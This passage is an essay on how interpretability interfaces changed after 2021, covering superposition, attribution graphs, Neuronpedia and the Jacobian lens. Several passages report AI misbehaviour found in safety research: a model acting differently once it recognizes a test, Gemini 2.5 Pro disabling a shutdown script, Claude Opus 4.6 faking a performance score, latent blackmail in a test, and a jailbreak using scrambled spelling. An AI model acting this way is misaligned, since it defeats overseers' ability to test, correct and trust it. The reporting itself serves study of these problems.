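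An ablation produces a number, so researchers can report the result without designing a display. This plausibly explains why interfaces lost importance, but it is an inference, and interventions don't have to replace interfaces. The activation atlas gave its makers the idea for the baseball patch, which they then tested on photographs, and the CoinRun group used an interface to decide which detectors to remove.

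Researchers also apply the standard unevenly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as producing causal, falsifiable explanations. But Saphra and Wiegreffe found that current papers rarely refer to causality and that many researchers call any inspection of a model's internals mechanistic. Gradient attribution, which the new term was meant to exclude, is again one of the field's tools.

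### Three features in two dimensions

Neurons were also often poor units for a display. *Zoom In* points out that if two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. It also describes a neuron in mixed4c that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The paper calls this superposition and suggests that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together.

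Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated the effect in small networks that had to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then recover it. With three equally important features that are rarely active and only two numbers to store them in, the best arrangement is a triangle, with the features 120 degrees apart:

fur = (1, 0), wheel = (−0.5, 0.87), text = (−0.5, −0.87)

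The names are invented for this example. The network stores an input by adding the vectors of the input's active features. It recovers a feature by multiplying each stored number by the matching number in that feature's vector, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero.

| Active features | Stored numbers | Totals for fur, wheel, text | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
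| Wheel | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Fur and wheel | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers any feature perfectly when it is active alone, but it returns two active features at half strength and outputs zero when all three are active. If each feature is independently active 1% of the time, only about 1% of inputs with an active feature have more than one, so the network can store a third feature with little added error. When features were active most of the time, the networks in the study stored only as many features as they had dimensions.

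Now suppose each stored number is a neuron, and someone makes a feature visualization for each. The first shows fur, the second shows a wheel, and neither shows text. The network would work equally well with all three directions turned by 60 degrees. But fur and text would then raise the first neuron's activation equally, so its picture could show either or a mixture of both. Someone couldn't tell from the two pictures that there are three features.

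Single neurons were much harder to interpret in language models. After studying InceptionV1 for thousands of hours, Olah and colleagues thought its neurons were typically understandable. But in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a neuron rarely corresponds to a clean feature. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so a semantic dictionary based on single neurons would have explained little.

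Researchers therefore looked for better units. In June 2022, the Transformer Circuits Thread described a change to the neurons that made more of them correspond to understandable concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* also discussed recovering feature directions from an ordinary model after training, which sparse autoencoders later did.

Superposition explains this shift in effort well, but not why the researchers stopped designing for users. By 2017 they had found a single neuron that responded to cats, foxes and cars, and they still went on to build interfaces. In 2018 they suggested basing a semantic dictionary on combinations of neurons. Once researchers have better units than single neurons, they can display those instead. The toy networks also have a known set of features, unlike real models, and Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which of their results would generalize.

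### Optimizing text

Feature visualization works because an optimizer can make a pixel slightly brighter and measure whether the activation rises. It can't do the same with text, because there is no token 1% of the way from "cat" to "car". It could adjust the vectors that represent tokens, but the results generally wouldn't match any real token, so nobody could read them as text.

This explanation is inferred from how the method works, and the timing is evidence against it as a cause of the original turn. The group had already begun to focus on weights while studying image classifiers, where optimization produced usable pictures. With text, people can also read the passages that activate a feature, and the Tübingen experiments suggest that real examples might have helped users more than optimized ones. A designer could have put passages in a semantic dictionary, just as *The Building Blocks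 of Interpretability* suggested sound clips for audio. The difficulty removed one component of the old interfaces, but it didn't rule out interfaces for language models.

### Too many features to inspect

The number of features became a problem as researchers tried to account for whole models. *Toy Models of Superposition* argues that a complete list of a model's features and the circuits they take part in would help show that the model will never deliberately deceive people. Such a list could be enormous, because language models store information about people who probably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens of text. A feature for such a person would almost never be active.

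Human tests of the 16,384 features that Neuronpedia lists for one layer of Gemma-2-2B would cost nearly $60,000 at the per-unit cost the Tübingen group had estimated for InceptionV1. Researchers therefore began to use language models to write and check the labels.

EleutherAI worked at this scale in 2024. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite an announcement by its researcher Nora Belrose that the team was releasing sparse autoencoders for every layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and building an automated pipeline to explain their features.

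Scale may help explain why researchers didn't return to the older displays, but not why they first moved on. Labelling by language models began in 2023, whereas the turn started between 2018 and 2021. In 2020, Olah and colleagues were proposing that people spend thousands of hours on individual neurons. Automated labelling does reduce the need for displays that help people work out a feature's meaning themselves, because a model studies the examples and a person may see only a short description. But a larger set of features also gives people more need for an interface to search it.

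### New colleagues and new readers

The people doing the research also changed. Seven people wrote *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, and three of them, Olah, Carter and Schubert, were among the six who wrote *Zoom In*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* had 25 authors, of whom only Olah had worked on either earlier article. That paper began with the risk that large language models would behave in unexpected and harmful ways, and presented reverse engineering as a way to find such problems.

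Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the community that formed around this work. Many newcomers came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed AI might threaten human existence and that understanding models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their findings on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups, and at invitation-only workshops. Charities concerned with AI risk gave millions of dollars in grants.

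By 2025, safety organizations and AI companies were prominent in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has co-authors from Apollo Research, a safety organization, from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from universities such as MIT, Harvard and Northeastern.

Researchers who write mainly for one another can assume that readers know the notation and can run the code, so they have less reason to spend 100 hours making a diagram that a newcomer can explore. Distill had rewarded such work, but it stopped publishing less than six months before the first Transformer Circuits paper.

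The changes in people and institutions are well documented, but their effect on interfaces is an inference. Saphra and Wiegreffe were explaining a split between two groups of language researchers, not a loss of interest in design. The dates fit the second stage of the turn better than the first, since *Zoom In* appeared in Distill with Carter as a co-author. Olah also worked in the field before and after the change, and the 2021 paper he co-wrote still defended interfaces.

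### The return to practical aims

The field's goal shifted again in late 2025, when Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, argued for judging research by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems connected to a concrete safety goal. Wiblin wrote in his introduction to an interview with Nanda that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

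The team's main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of the tests, apparently because it recognized that they were tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, much as a user of the font tool could subtract boldness, the rate rose to about 8%. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The DeepMind researchers read the model's written reasoning, suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it, and changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority. The model then always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations.

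The team also reconsidered sparse autoencoders, which it had studied for much of 2024. It had measured how accurately they reconstructed activations with few features, but didn't know how much accuracy was enough. It had also expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still found autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but reduced its work on them.

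*Zoom In* had objected to judging methods by their usefulness. The DeepMind team brought usefulness back as a standard, but they meant usefulness for safety work, not for helping a wider group of people understand a model. One proxy task does resemble a user study. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and others tried to discover it. But the participants were also researchers, and the test measured whether they found the goal, not how well a display had taught them about the model.

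*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that once researchers measure both understanding and performance on tasks, performance crowds out understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that major discoveries often come from curiosity and have unpredictable uses. The team accepted that its approach might miss some breakthroughs and said that part of the field should continue doing basic science.

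When the search for complete mechanisms lost support, the DeepMind team turned to safety tasks. If that search alone had kept researchers from designing for users, some of their effort might have returned to interfaces. The team's decision suggests that employers and audiences also mattered by then, although one team's decision is limited evidence.

The change of goal and the new standard of evidence best explain how the turn began, because Olah and colleagues stated the new goal at the time and it came before the move to language models. Superposition best explains why the next years of work went into finding features instead of displaying them. The change in people and institutions probably helped the turn last, but its link to interfaces is inferred. The explanations based on text and scale are weaker still.

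## What interfaces did mechanistic research build after 2021, and for whom?

Mechanistic researchers kept building interfaces. Anthropic published interactive feature browsers with its sparse autoencoder papers of 2023 and 2024, and in March 2025 it released a viewer for tracing how a language model reaches an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes this viewer and calls "finding abstractions and interfaces that manage the cognitive load" one of the fundamental challenges of interpretability. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* made a similar argument, and Olah and Carter co-authored both papers. But the 2025 paper says its interface is for "a researcher".

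The newer tools differ in who uses them, what tasks they are used for, what users can change, and whether anyone has measured their usefulness.

### Reading a feature from examples

A feature browser gives each feature its own page. In the version used for *Circuit Tracing*, which resembles the one from 2024, the page shows passages that strongly activate the feature, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and passages that activate it less. It also lists the next tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. The weaker examples matter because people in the Tübingen experiments did much worse when the test images were slightly less extreme than the ones they had studied.

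Researchers use these pages to label features. They sometimes start from a label written by a language model, but Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. Usually nobody knows the correct label, so nobody can count the mistakes. Arithmetic is an exception because there are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. The team could run all of them through the model and see exactly which ones activated a feature.

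Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from passages alone. For example, they had thought that one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it actually responded when the two numbers ended in 6 and 9. Both labels fitted the passages, because two such numbers always add up to a number ending in 5. But 27 + 18, which equals 45, would activate the feature only if the first label were right. Ameisen and colleagues expect labels to be worse for less clear-cut subjects, such as refusing a request, which involves many features.

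A label can also be too broad. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small production model, completed with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, although someone browsing the features might label several of them "say 'during'".

### From a prompt to a graph

The 2025 viewer adds the connections between features by displaying an attribution graph, in which the nodes are mainly features and the edges show how strongly one node affected another on a particular prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, introduce it with an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state that Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence with "Austin", and the researchers wanted to know whether the model first works out that the state is Texas or has memorized the answer.

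Getting from the prompt to an explanation takes five steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP layers with a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce their outputs from a large set of features. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token.
2. Freeze the attention patterns at their values for this prompt, and add error terms for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The substitute model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
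3. Compute the edge from each active feature to each later one by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight between them.
4. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the answer.
5. Label and group the remaining nodes in the viewer.

The third step is a form of the attribution formula from 2018. In an invented example, the feature "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the feature "say Austin", and "capital" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4. Multiplying each pair gives edges of 2.0 and 1.2. If an error term contributes −0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.0. The edges add up exactly because the method has frozen or replaced every part of the model that would make them interact. The result is exact for the substitute model, which may reach the same answer in a different way from the real one.

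In the viewer, users can click a node to see its passages and connections, then follow the strongest edges back towards the prompt. They can collect the nodes that seem important in a smaller graph and merge nodes with similar roles into a "supernode". In a prompt about the invented National Digital Analytics Group, for example, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers merged them because the model was completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered. They grouped nodes by hand because no automated method they tried could produce all the groupings they needed.

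The Dallas graph has a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another that starts from "capital". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps, although it also uses a shortcut.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the fourth step largely determines what a user sees. The table shows the effect of removing more or fewer nodes for one prompt about an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, as opposed to error terms or deleted nodes:

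| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 27 nodes is manageable, but it leaves out about two fifths of the input. Other graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges after pruning. "Building Blocks" made the same trade-off between completeness and manageable size when it compressed 528 channels into six groups.

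Readability also influenced the choice of transcoder. In an ordinary transcoder, each feature affects only the layer it belongs to. Ameisen and colleagues let each feature contribute to all later layers as well, which shortened the average path between prompt and answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the ordinary version showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the new version merged into features in the first layer. But the ordinary version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the new version hid this interaction. If the real model does this too, the simpler graph misrepresents how the model works.

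### Testing an explanation

The graph describes a substitute for the real model, so it provides only hypotheses about the real model itself. To test them, researchers change features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

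Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results. This partly answers the older complaint that researchers keep changing a method until its output makes sense to them.

The arithmetic results were less consistent. The model correctly answers 95 to 36 + 59. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The two pathways in the graph, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum, still behaved largely as predicted.

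These tests are also fairly coarse. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once, check the direction of the effect, and use the layer where the effect is largest. Some of the agreement is automatic, because the procedure fixes the activations before a chosen layer at values that already include the predicted direct effects. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

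In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the measured effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the substitute model and the real one. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than single steps.

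Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. If every attempt took three hours, each satisfying result would take about 12 hours of work, though researchers may abandon unpromising graphs sooner. Both published figures come from the people who built the tool, and a newcomer would probably need longer.

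One common reason the method fails is that it doesn't explain attention. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction comes from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. Elhage and colleagues had explained this kind of behaviour in 2021 with induction heads, so Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their method might be a step backwards here.

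The method also failed when a user scrambled the spelling and capitalization of a request for malicious software. Claude refused, but almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words. This is a serious weakness for a safety tool, because people who try to get around a model's safeguards often use unusual text.

The most persuasive evidence for the viewer is a result its users didn't expect. They set out to show that Claude writes rhyming poetry one word at a time and looks for a rhyme only at the end of the line. In a graph for a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active before the second line began. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. As with the baseball in the activation atlas, the researchers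 used the display to form a hypothesis, then tested it. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan.

### Neuronpedia and the open-source tracer

Two months later, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making attribution graphs and a version of the viewer on Neuronpedia, the website for browsing features. Users can enter their own prompt, generate a graph, annotate it and share it. They can also change a feature's value and see the effect on the model's output. The library has the same viewer as the original papers, according to *circuit-tracer*, its page in the public software catalogue PyPI.

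Neuronpedia now does much of what OpenAI's Microscope was built to do, giving researchers shared pages to cite when they make claims about a model. Microscope held pictures made in advance, but Neuronpedia lets people investigate new prompts and test explanations by intervening on the model. A later version of Neuronpedia lets users steer nodes and supernodes from within a graph.

Neuronpedia reported in an early post that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs. This shows considerable interest, but like page views of interactive articles, it doesn't measure how many users understood what they saw. Learning to read a graph takes some effort. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the interpretability company Goodfire made a two-part video course called *Attribution Graphs for Dummies*.

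For Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, Neuronpedia offers graphs with an additional type of node that represents attention. Selecting one of these nodes shows which pairs of features led the model to attend from one token to another, information that the "Aunt Sally" graph lacks.

Outside users can choose their own questions, but their choice of models is limited because making a graph requires the model's weights and a transcoder trained on it. The first release demonstrated the tools on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, which are far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots. Neuronpedia later added Gemma 3. Someone who wants to know why Claude gave a particular answer can't trace it on Neuronpedia, because Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's weights.

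### Reading words instead of graphs

In July 2026, Anthropic published a simpler kind of display. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which turns the activation vector at one layer and token into a ranked list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later in the text.

To build the lens for a layer, the researchers compute how small changes in its activation vector affect the vectors in the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts:

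J = average of ∂(final vector) / ∂(vector at this layer)

To read an activation vector *h*, the method multiplies it by J and applies the model's final step, which turns a vector into a score for every token. Averaging over many prompts shows what a vector generally makes the model more likely to say, rather than how the model uses it in one context.

The team's interactive viewer shows the top word for each token at each layer. Users can select a token or a layer to see the full rankings, and pin a word to follow its rank through the model. In one example, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

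This display resembles a semantic dictionary with words in place of pictures. The "Building Blocks" article warned against reducing a neuron to a word, and this display has the same weakness. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its results are also mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the model.

Researchers can test what the lens shows by changing the underlying pattern and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through the model. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test they replaced "France" with "China", and Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency changed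 to match.

The lens is also meant for people who check models for dangerous behaviour. In an audit before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model typed the false values. In a test designed to tempt Claude Sonnet 4.5 into blackmail, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. Sonnet 4.5 never resorted to blackmail in this test, so a transcript would have shown only good behaviour. When the researchers switched off these and similar patterns, the model sometimes resorted to blackmail.

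A list of words is easier to read than a graph, but also easier to over-interpret. "Manipulation" could reflect an intention to deceive, or just the model's recognition of the kind of act it was carrying out. The swaps show that the model uses these patterns, but they don't test whether people interpret the words correctly. In the study by Colin and colleagues, participants felt most confident about the network whose features they were worst at locating, so a display that seems clear needs to be tested on people at least as much as a confusing one.

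Anthropic released code for the method and worked with Neuronpedia on a public demonstration for open models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the lens to a wider technical audience and reproduces a small example on an open model. By August 2026, Neuronpedia also listed tools for translating a model's activations into text and monitoring its character.

### Interfaces for people who don't study models

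In 2024, Chen and colleagues presented TalkTuner, a dashboard that shows chatbot users the chatbot's internal model of who they are and lets them change it. They also ran a user study to examine how the dashboard worked for its intended audience.

Users can check this dashboard against what they know about themselves, an advantage that most users of interpretability tools lack. If it shows an adult as a child, the adult can see the mistake and correct it. The user can't tell from the display alone whether the chatbot or the dashboard's reading of it is wrong, although changing the setting and comparing the chatbot's answers would give some indication.

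Other public tools let people see the effect of a feature without studying how the model works. In 2024, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version of its model in which researchers had strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Willison recalls it as "delightful" in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Users could see how the feature affected what the model said, but they couldn't choose the feature. Neuronpedia's steering tool lets them choose, but they have to find a feature worth changing.

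Goodfire's 2025 tool for painting with concepts resembles a proposal made six years earlier in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*. An artist would use an atlas as a palette, dipping a brush into a "tree" activation and painting with it. The artist would arrange activations on a grid, and an optimizer would search for an image that produced the same grid in the network. The article also suggested using activations to search large image collections for visual qualities that are hard to put into words.

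An activation atlas would have been an awkward palette because an artist couldn't have separated what was mixed together in each cell. Sparse autoencoder features work better as a palette.

Painting with concepts is close to what Carter and Nielsen wanted from AI in 2017, and it has the same limitation as their font tool. Someone could paint this way for a long time and learn little about how the network represents a tree.

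The interfaces built since 2021 best serve researchers who have access to a model's weights and many hours to spend on it. Students and independent researchers can use much of the same software on small open models. Other readers mostly get finished results. Lindsey and colleagues provide their full viewer next to each case study, but say that it takes time to master and that readers can follow the paper without it, because simplified diagrams present all the key results. The interactive diagrams in a Distill article, by contrast, were meant for its readers. Ordinary users of commercial chatbots are served worst. They can't run the tracing tools on those models, and they can get a dashboard such as TalkTuner only if the company that runs the chatbot provides it or gives others access to the model's activations.

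## What was lost when designing for users stopped being the aim?

In 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* called for research that joined machine learning with human-computer interaction. Seven years later, Sharkey and colleagues still listed such work among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. In an appendix, they ask how to show a model's internals intuitively, make its mechanisms understandable to non-experts, and help auditors and policy makers. Researchers in the field therefore recognize a gap, but only part of it is a loss, because some of what is missing now was also missing in 2018.

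### A shared way to describe designs

The 2018 grammar gave designers a single vocabulary for comparing interfaces, and at least one researcher used it the same year. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* proposed adding human-defined concepts as another substrate. Users could then write rules about these concepts, for example that snow in the background shouldn't count as evidence for a husky, and developers could train the network to follow them.

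The grammar doesn't seem to have become common knowledge. Huang, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, present a new framework for designing interfaces to a network's internals. Their bibliography includes neither the 2018 article nor Carter and Nielsen's essay. They describe an interface by four choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Inspect, steer or edit |
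| Target | Activations, components, circuits or weights |
| What the target represents | A concept, a computation, information about the user, or a behaviour |
| Purpose | Understanding the mechanism, making sense of something else, supporting a decision, auditing, or control |

The scheme gives 240 combinations, but Huang and colleagues rule out steering through weights, which leaves 220. They place 11 existing tools in the scheme. Eight work on activations and none on weights, a substrate the 2018 article had suggested.

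The new scheme includes an interface's purpose among the designer's choices, which the 2018 grammar did not. But the new scheme treats visual form as a result of the other choices. A designer couldn't use it to distinguish showing a neuron as a picture from showing it as a word, a difference the 2018 article presented as important. Neither paper tests whether its scheme leads to better interfaces, so it is unknown how much was lost in practice when the grammar was forgotten.

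Researchers still develop shared notations for other purposes. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) adapts a notation by Penrose so that each diagram of a network translates directly into code. He uses it to describe the main parts of Steerling-8B, an interpretable language model, in 33 lines. The notation describes what a network computes, but not what a person sees or does.

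### Human scale

"Building Blocks" changed the mathematics to suit the user by compressing a layer into a few groups chosen for the user's question. Later researchers chose their units first and then used labels, search and rankings to deal with people's limits, which may have been a loss.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini faced this problem in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that sorts news articles into four classes. In the layer they studied, the model represents each token with 768 numbers. Their sparse autoencoder rewrites these as a combination of 8 features from a set of 6,144. This makes each token easier to describe, but anyone trying to understand the whole layer has eight times as many things to look at.

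Their tool, SAEfarer, ranks features by how they relate to the model's answers. If a feature is active in 50 articles, and the model labels 20 of them "Business" when they belong under science and technology, the feature scores 40% for that error. A user investigating the error can start with the highest-scoring features. A feature active in only five articles, two of them with this error, would get the same score, so the tool also shows how often each feature is active.

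Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability tried SAEfarer in a pilot study that didn't compare it with another tool. They found the rankings helpful, but most also wanted to see all the features active in a given text, and some wanted groups of features that are active together. A ranking helps people decide where to look first, but it doesn't combine features into larger units as the 2018 method did.

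The need to keep explanations small enough for a person to follow still influences methods to some extent. Sparse autoencoders are trained to use only a few features at once, and Anthropic's circuit tracing team chose its transcoder partly because it gave shorter paths. This constraint has survived better in explanations of single inputs than in overviews of a whole layer.

### Checking a claim from outside

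Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a fixed display is valuable because people who look at the same heatmap or circuit can criticize it, share it and reach a consensus. Distill's interactive diagrams let readers do this, and Neuronpedia now gives them more ways to do so.

However, outsiders can no longer examine many of the models that researchers write about, such as Claude. This loss comes from companies' decisions about what to release, and better interfaces wouldn't reverse it.

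Outsiders also need to know how to test a feature's label fairly. SAEfarer's users can type in their own text to see whether it activates a feature. If they copy a highlighted passage from the tool's examples, the feature may respond differently, because other words in the original article also affected it. Some of the PhD students had trouble reproducing what they had seen. A less experienced reader might conclude the label was wrong.

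### Designers among the authors

The author credits of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* show how closely design and theory were connected. Satyanarayan built most of the final interfaces, with design help from Carter, and also worked out the grammar with Olah. Some of this collaboration continued, since Carter co-authored Anthropic's 2025 papers on circuit tracing.

It's harder to tell how far the two research communities have drifted apart. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) examined citations from 2015 to 2024 in machine learning, computer vision and language processing, but not in human-computer interaction. Each of the three fields cited itself 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as it would have if citations had been spread evenly.

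An older analysis, described in *Explaining Explanations* (2018), covered 289 core papers on explainable AI and 12,412 papers that cited them. It divided them into nine communities. Interpretable machine learning was one, and interaction design was part of another. The fields were therefore already separate while Distill was publishing, as the "Building Blocks" article also said. The analysis predates most mechanistic research, and neither it nor the newer one shows how often mechanistic researchers and interface researchers cite each other.

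Even communities that study the same models have been slow to merge. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many language researchers at first criticized mechanistic researchers for rediscovering existing methods, but the dispute led to a productive exchange. Many language researchers now call their work mechanistic, but Saphra and Wiegreffe say that sharing the term has not fully united the two groups. Interface researchers have less in common with either group, so they may be even slower to merge with them.

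### New ways to think

Carter and Nielsen wanted people to learn from what a model had discovered. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, they imagine a generative model trained only on paintings made before cubism and ask whether someone exploring it might discover cubism. An auditor asks a narrower question, such as whether a model is biased, and can answer it without learning anything new about painting, fonts or language.

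The 11 tools that Huang and colleagues classify allow a rough test of whether this aim survived. Three are for "sensemaking", which means using what a model has learned to understand something else, but none of these is designed for lay users. The three tools that are designed for lay users serve decisions, control or auditing. Huang and colleagues propose, but haven't built, a tool of the older kind, in which students would select lines from *Macbeth*, see which stylistic devices a model had detected, and change them to see how the text developed.

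Researchers who work with experts still pursue this aim. Kim and colleagues cite Schut and colleagues (2025), who taught chess grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero, a program with superhuman chess knowledge. This resembles the cubism example, but the motive is different. Carter and Nielsen thought that learning chess would remain worthwhile even if machines played it better, whereas Kim and colleagues worry that people will understand less and less of the systems around them.

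This is probably the most serious loss. A field that judges its work by measurable tests will tend to neglect an aim that its own advocates called subjective and hard to measure.

### What the programme never had

The Distill researchers didn't routinely test their work with users, so that practice can't have been lost. Few of their colleagues did so either. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method and 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate because they were counted using a language model, whose answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of 25.

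*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a share of 0.7%. It searched a wider literature by keyword and counted only papers with empirical evidence that people understood the explanations, so the two percentages aren't comparable. Moshkovitz and colleagues also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

Mechanistic researchers have a partial defence, because Moshkovitz and colleagues mainly criticise methods that claim to help particular groups of people, and exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding. That exemption fits *Zoom In*, which examined whether claims about a network were true, but it fits less well when researchers offer tools from such research to auditors.

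The Distill programme also had no good way to compare models. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* mentioned such comparisons as a future possibility and identified the difficulty as matching one network's neurons to another's. Activation atlases didn't solve this. Mechanistic researchers have since made progress with crosscoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders. A crosscoder learns one set of features for several models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. Researchers can then look for features that two models share or that only one has.

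Carter and Nielsen's long-term test was use outside research, and there was also little evidence of that. They could name artists such as Mario Klingemann and Mike Tyka, who were making art with generative networks, but this work doesn't show that Distill's displays helped anyone outside research understand a network.

### What the later work gained

Mechanistic researchers have developed techniques that cover more of a model's behaviour, as the 2018 article called for. Huang and colleagues list sparse autoencoders for large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, for medical images, and for speech recognition, where researchers used features to reduce false detections of speech. The 2017 method could not have been applied to most of these systems.

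Researchers can also use interventions to test their explanations. An experiment on the network can show that a label is wrong even when everyone who reads it finds it convincing. This matters for users too, because designers can't keep a display from misleading people unless they can check whether it is true.

The gains have limits. Huang and colleagues note that steering can fail on unfamiliar inputs and unintentionally change unrelated behaviour, and that one concept can split into several features as an autoencoder grows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* raises the question of whether researchers could do the same safety tasks equally well without interpretability. That is the right comparison, because researchers justify the field by its use in those tasks.

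It was reasonable to put causal tests first, because a polished interface built on unreliable explanations could have misled more people. But the gains from causal testing didn't require researchers to stop designing for users. The two kinds of work competed for time, money and recognition, though each could have improved the other.

### Letting a model explain itself

Language models could replace the old interfaces, because people can talk to them. Kim, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind call their version agentic interpretability. The language model takes the initiative in a conversation over many turns and tracks what the user knows, to help the user build a better mental model of the system.

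Kim and colleagues give hypothetical examples and report no experiment. In one, a language model based on AlphaZero detects that a chess player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then sets puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone. They also suggest giving a model's own concepts new names. A new word could stand for whatever the model treats as a good answer, so that the user and the model can discuss how this differs from the ordinary meaning of "good".

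Conversation has several weaknesses as a source of explanations:

- A deceptive model could mislead the user, and even a cooperative one often doesn't know why it behaves as it does.
- A conversation may never touch on an important behaviour, so it can't provide a complete account.
- Each user has a different conversation, which leaves no common display for people to examine. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary for people to check and correct.

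They therefore consider direct inspection of a model's internals a better fit for high-stakes uses. They also propose that researchers question a model while changing its activations, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with effects the researchers could measure.

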